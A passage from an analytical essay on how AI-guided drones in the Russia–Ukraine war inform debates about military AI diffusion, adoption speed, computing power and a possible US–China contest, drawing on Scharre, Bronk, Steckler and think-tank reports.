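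It is harder to establish that the two sides' AI guidance is equally effective in battle. Russia's claim for the Lancet is close to the CSIS range for Ukrainian drones, but the Lancet costs many times more than an FPV drone and attacks different targets. Kofman's finding of parity in 2025 covers the whole drone contest near the front, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

Third parties already have access to the components, and Russia has started to market finished systems. At the 2025 Dubai Airshow it showed an export version of the Lancet, and the reconnaissance drone that works with it can now detect and track targets automatically.

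### Fog, decoys and changing scenery

Zagorodnyuk expects autonomy to grow, but he wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons often fall short of expectations and that "much of the 'intelligence' behind drone warfare is still human". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly argued in June 2025 that drones still needed people to identify targets and retrain the software for new surroundings. The V2Us without modems have since weakened the argument that a drone must stay in contact with an operator. The Zaporizhzhia drone's failure to get past a building supports Zagorodnyuk's doubts about performance. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, September 2026) still placed a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones a few years away.

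Bad weather affects even the simpler systems, because image recognition depends on a usable image. In the autumn of 2025 Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine responded by fitting many of the drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. Axe, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, credits this change with ending the Russian advantage. Russia's average gains fell from about 70 square kilometres a day at the start of December to about 10 at the end of the month. The fog hampered human pilots too, but recognition software trained on daylight video also needs training on thermal images.

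Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. Under terminal guidance the pilot still picks the target, so a decoy has to fool a person. Decoys may become more useful as drones take over that choice, because they will then only have to fool the software. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage confuse recognition software, but that well-trained software can spot some that people miss. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new images. Ukraine's defence ministry tests recognition models on pictures of the same tank in different colours, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

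Software can also lose much of its value when the fighting moves. Early in 2022, Ukrainian volunteers trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in video from roadside cameras. After Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine, most of the footage came from drones, where the angles were different and the objects much smaller, so the volunteers had to assemble new training data. But the team behind a Ukrainian network of microphones needs only about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type to train its software, which it then updates remotely. Recognition software needs repeated updates as conditions change, and an army with fresh battlefield data can make them more easily than one without it.

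### Small models on cheap chips

A drone's recognition model has a narrow job, such as finding a vehicle in a picture and following it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that his company's AI is "very different" from the kind in the data centres that power Claude, Anthropic's large AI model, and compared his drones to calculators. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images because small models run on cheap chips and are easy to update. The defence ministry's developers also found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one general model.

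A government that wants this kind of AI needs cheap processors, free software, combat footage and some competent engineers. Russia had the engineers and the footage, and it could smuggle in the processors a parcel at a time. Training the most advanced large models takes data centres full of far more powerful chips, which are much harder to smuggle, though the finished models may spread in other ways.

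Russia acknowledges in its national strategy that it has limited access to advanced computing, and CSIS found that it is not competing to build the most capable AI models. Its developers adapt models that American, European and Chinese companies have released. Russia has put terminal guidance on thousands of drones without being a serious competitor in large models, so its success with drones is weak evidence of how quickly China could match an American lead in more advanced AI.

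## The case that some advantages last, and the limits of the comparison with China

### Adoption capacity

Armies can usually copy a weapon faster than they can learn to fight with it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) explains this with Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, in which adoption speed depends on money and on how much a military has to reorganise to use a technology at scale. A single unit can start flying FPV drones without changing much else, but using thousands a day changes how a whole army trains, supplies itself and plans. The theory fits Russia's record, since Russian troops were flying FPV drones by 2023 but reached parity near the front only in late 2025.

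Although Scharre is a leading advocate of the view that technology spreads fast, he accepts much of this and argues that methods matter more than advanced equipment. His main evidence is Stephen Biddle's finding that enemies in land wars were on average less than three years apart in technology, which leaves training and tactics to explain much of who won. In Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, the U.S. Air Force flew its drones from bases in the United States, where crews could work continuously. The Army sent its crews to the war zone, so at any time about two-thirds of its operators were at home between deployments and not flying.

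Biddle's three-year average is a limited guide to the present. Three years is nine to twelve of Kofman's adaptation cycles, which would be an enormous gap in Ukraine. The average may also include some very one-sided wars. The study covers only land wars, while the United States and China would fight mostly at sea and in the air.

### The mid-range campaign of 2026

Russia was the first to do serious damage with mid-range drones. In the summer and autumn of 2025 it closed important supply roads near Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole, which probably helped its troops advance, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In November it began fitting cheap Molniya drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A Molniya normally flies about 30 kilometres. The satellite link was hard to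 jam and let Russian pilots steer one by live video to a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front and pick out individual trucks. At the turn of the year Russia appeared to pose the greater mid-range threat, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz*.

On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its satellite network. Within three weeks ISW found that Russia was less able to hit supply lines at long range. Russia was vulnerable because it depended on a foreign company's satellites and had no comparable network of its own, not because Ukraine had invented a countermeasure in the usual sense.

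Ukraine meanwhile expanded its own attacks. The manufacturer Trypillian told Kryzhanivska (2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) that in the first months of 2026 the government ordered about five times as many mid-range drones as in all of 2025. By late May, Ukrainian strikes had made it harder for Russia to use the highway from Rostov to Crimea, according to Gwara Media's *Ukrainian mid-range, frontline drone attacks limit Russian logistics, ISW reports*. Horowitz and colleagues noted that some roads Russia had used since 2022 had become unusable. *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at the end of November that the defence ministry had confirmed hits on several Iskander and S-400 systems in recent months.

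Russia had not matched this campaign by mid-November, according to Jack Watling's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published by RUSI. Without Starlink, Russian pilots still struggled to steer drones onto moving targets far behind the front. They were starting to manage it with mesh networks, in which a chain of radios relays signals between the pilot and a distant drone. Russia was also adding air defences, interceptors and specialised jammers. But Watling found Ukraine much better coordinated and more skilled at these attacks.

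Ukraine had therefore kept its lead from the spring until at least mid-November, or roughly two of Kofman's cycles. Russia already had mid-range drones and had used them first, but it could not get the same results from them. Mid-range drones also take longer to improve than FPV drones. Trypillian's commercial director told Radio Khartia, in an interview Kryzhanivska quotes, that extending a drone's range from 50 to 150 kilometres means redesigning its aerodynamics, which takes months.

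Ukraine's lead has a weakness similar to the one that ended Russia's. It controls many of its mid-range drones through Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, and RUSI expects American interference with the terminals to make the strikes less efficient.

### Sea drones, mass production and ballistic missiles

Ukraine's advantage in the Black Sea has lasted for years, partly because Ukraine kept changing its drone boats. Early models rammed ships and exploded. In 2025, Magura V7 boats shot down Russian Su-30 fighters with Sidewinder missiles, and a model introduced in 2026 launches aerial drones that can attack radars on shore. Horowitz and colleagues report that the Russian fleet was still within range after retreating from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. The boats can be jammed, however. Electronic warfare recently pushed one off course, and it exploded in a Romanian port.

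Russia's most durable strength is mass production. It launches an average of 6,500 large one-way attack drones a month, according to Kofman. Ukraine had become good at shooting down the propeller-driven models, but Russia then began sending more jet-powered drones, which RUSI says fly too high for Ukraine's cheap interceptors. Russia regained an advantage that Ukraine had been reducing, and entered the winter with the stronger long-range campaign.

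By 2024, Ukraine had repeatedly pioneered new ways to use drones, and Russia had adapted and then outproduced it. CNAS (2024) saw this as a warning for American planners who hope to out-innovate China over Taiwan. Two years later the warning still applies to long-range drones, though Ukraine's mid-range campaign shows that the larger producer does not always catch up quickly. Russia also struggles to turn its output into victories on the ground. Kofman points out that it has lost many of the battalion and regimental commanders who knew how to run large offensives, and that replacing their experience will take years.

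Defences against ballistic missiles have spread very slowly because they are difficult to build. The United States signed the first contract for its THAAD interceptor system in 1992 and fielded it in 2008. In the 2026 war with Iran, it used 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors and about half of its Patriots, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years. Ukraine partly gets round the problem by striking Iskander launchers, because a cheap drone can destroy a launcher on the ground even though it can't stop the missile in flight. But Ukraine first has to find the launcher, which can move.

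### Slow adoption in the United States

Most of the drones that the Pentagon's Replicator programme delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason it produced hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and a committee from the services chose the aircraft. Units then received the drones without new doctrine for using them.

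By June 2026, the newer "drone dominance" programme had shipped at most 13 percent of the drones ordered. That is weak evidence of failure, since the programme was just getting started. Its first competition is better evidence about American industry. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone scored 99.3 out of 100 and beat the runner-up by more than ten points.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and uses autonomous drones as his test case.

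| Barrier | An example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition models for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones, which some units left at home |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another managed its munition |
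| Political obstacles | Congressional committees repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers cannot use cheap Chinese parts and pay workers about ten times as much as Ukrainian firms |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 |
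| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to attack |

War can lower many of these barriers. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a major war with China to have a similar effect on American politics and bureaucracy, but he doubts that the United States could build factories and retrain units before the fighting was decided.

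The United States can sometimes move quickly even without a threat to its survival. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from the Shahed. American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. Scharre points out that the military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about eighteen months after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made countering roadside bombs a priority in 2007. Horowitz's theory would predict this speed, because both cases involved a well-understood machine that soldiers could use without much reorganisation.

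Slow adoption helps an innovator only if its rival adopts even more slowly. Steckler's evidence is about American forces, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how well Chinese forces would absorb AI. If they reorganise faster than American forces, China will have the lasting advantage.

### Bronk's objection

Bronk argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that lessons from Ukraine often do not carry over to a war with China. Small drones dominate the front in Ukraine because two land armies face each other along more than 600 miles of thinly held lines and neither controls the air. He thinks that even there, Russia's heavy glide bombs did more than drones to drive Ukrainian troops out of fortified positions in 2024 and 2025. Russian aircraft release these bombs from more than 40 miles behind the front, and the largest weigh three tonnes.

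In the Pacific, the United States would have to fight across thousands of miles of ocean. The fibre-optic FPV drones common in Ukraine reach about 15 miles. American fighters have a combat radius of roughly 350 to 600 miles, so even they would need tankers, which would have to fly dangerously close to Chinese missiles and fighters. Drones with enough range and performance would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and the stealthy ones meant to fly alongside fighters could cost $20 million to $30 million. Bronk does see a use for small drones on Taiwan's beaches, where defenders could send huge numbers of them against a landing force.

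He also points out that China has the world's largest drone industry, yet its military concentrates on crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. China is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. It already has about 60 modern airborne radar aircraft, which direct other forces over long distances, while the US Air Force had 16 serviceable ones in late 2025, all nearly obsolete.

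This is a strong argument against buying drones at the expense of ships and aircraft, but it gives little reason to expect a new offset. Bronk calls the remaining American edge in air and naval forces "slim" and says some Chinese missiles are starting to outperform their American equivalents. China has closed most of the gap, though it took decades rather than the months Russia might have needed to match a cheap drone.

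Differences between Russia and China also make Ukraine an uncertain guide to how quickly China would respond. AEI's *The Future of War* describes Russia as relatively weak in conventional forces for a great power, and far behind China in mass-producing modern weapons. If Russia can copy a cheap drone within months, China can probably do it at least as fast. But Russia's long struggle to copy mid-range tactics is weaker evidence about China, which has more engineers and factories and its own satellite industry.

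### Iran's attacks on American bases

Zagorodnyuk argues that cheap drones are a serious problem for advanced militaries too, and cites Iran's attacks on American forces and Gulf states in 2026 as evidence. He concedes that Ukraine took up drones because it lacked aircraft and infantry, but he rejects the idea that they are a "poor man's airpower" that a country with a modern air force can ignore.

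The United States dominated the air over Iran and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in the 39-day war. Iran still destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven service members. Scharre concludes that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and weaker enemies.

Scharre's most striking examples, however, involve missiles. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft, which cut the American E-3 fleet to 15, and struck five refuelling tankers. Bronk expected China to attack these kinds of aircraft with missiles. These strikes therefore support Bronk's account of what would matter in the Pacific as much as they support Scharre's.

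Drones probably did more harm by using up American defences. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, over 100 times the usual estimate for a Shahed. An interceptor fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile, and American forces in Asia would need the same interceptors against China. The United States now has cheaper options, including Merops interceptor drones at around $15,000 each, but not yet enough of them.

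Distance limits this comparison too. Many of Iran's targets lay just across the Gulf, while Guam is thousands of kilometres from China. American bases in Japan are much closer, so cheap long-range drones are a more serious threat to them. Iran's attacks show that China could use such drones to wear down American defences before or during a missile attack, but not that drones would decide the war.

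### Large AI models and computing power

The American military also used large AI models against Iran to help analysts sort through intelligence and plan strikes. The models ran inside Maven, a targeting system that combines information from many sources. According to an American intelligence official cited by Steckler, image-recognition software had raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler notes that faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

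Scharre expects China's military to have models with the same capabilities within months. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A developer sends an advanced model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs far less than developing the abilities from scratch, and it partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. Scharre cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best models anyone could download were three months behind the leading ones.

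That estimate is over a year old, and an American lead could last longer. Companies can keep their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and a rival can't easily distil a model it can't access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the best cyber capabilities of the time would be openly available in 12 to 18 months. A lead might even grow if better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

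Differences in computing power could matter more than differences between models. Scharre compares computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age, because a military needs chips to run AI as well as to train it. If two militaries have the same model but one has ten times the computing power, that military can analyse ten times as much intelligence or run ten times as many AI agents. Russia's experience with drones supports the comparison, because Russia needed factories as well as designs to catch up with Ukraine.

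The United States and its allies control important parts of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Scharre therefore wants tighter export controls, along with sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. But American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although none had arrived by April. China is also making progress with older chip-making equipment that the controls do not cover.

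### What an 18-month lead would be worth

Scharre does not expect any of these measures to give the United States an enduring advantage. He hopes they could extend a three-month lead to 18 months, which would give the military time to learn to use new models. If American forces needed 12 months to put a new model to good use, to take a hypothetical figure, a three-month lead would mean that China had an equivalent model nine months before they were ready. An 18-month lead would let them use theirs for six months before China had one.

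China would also need time to adopt the model. The American lead in actual use equals the lead in access, plus China's adoption time, minus America's. With American adoption still at 12 months, the results are:

| China's adoption time | With a 3-month lead in access | With an 18-month lead in access |
|---|---|---|
| None | China ahead by 9 months | United States ahead by 6 months |
| 6 months | China ahead by 3 months | United States ahead by 12 months |
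| 12 months | United States ahead by 3 months | United States ahead by 18 months |

A country that gets the better model first can therefore still be second to use it well. Cutting American adoption time by six months would help as much as extending the lead in access by six months, and would not require keeping anything from China.

The Pentagon has made AI models available to three million people on its networks, and over one million have used them. Its 2026 AI strategy set up a board that meets monthly to waive internal rules that slow adoption. Scharre welcomes these steps but wants the Pentagon to track how much computing power its forces use and whether AI makes their work faster or more accurate, since the number of users doesn't measure either.
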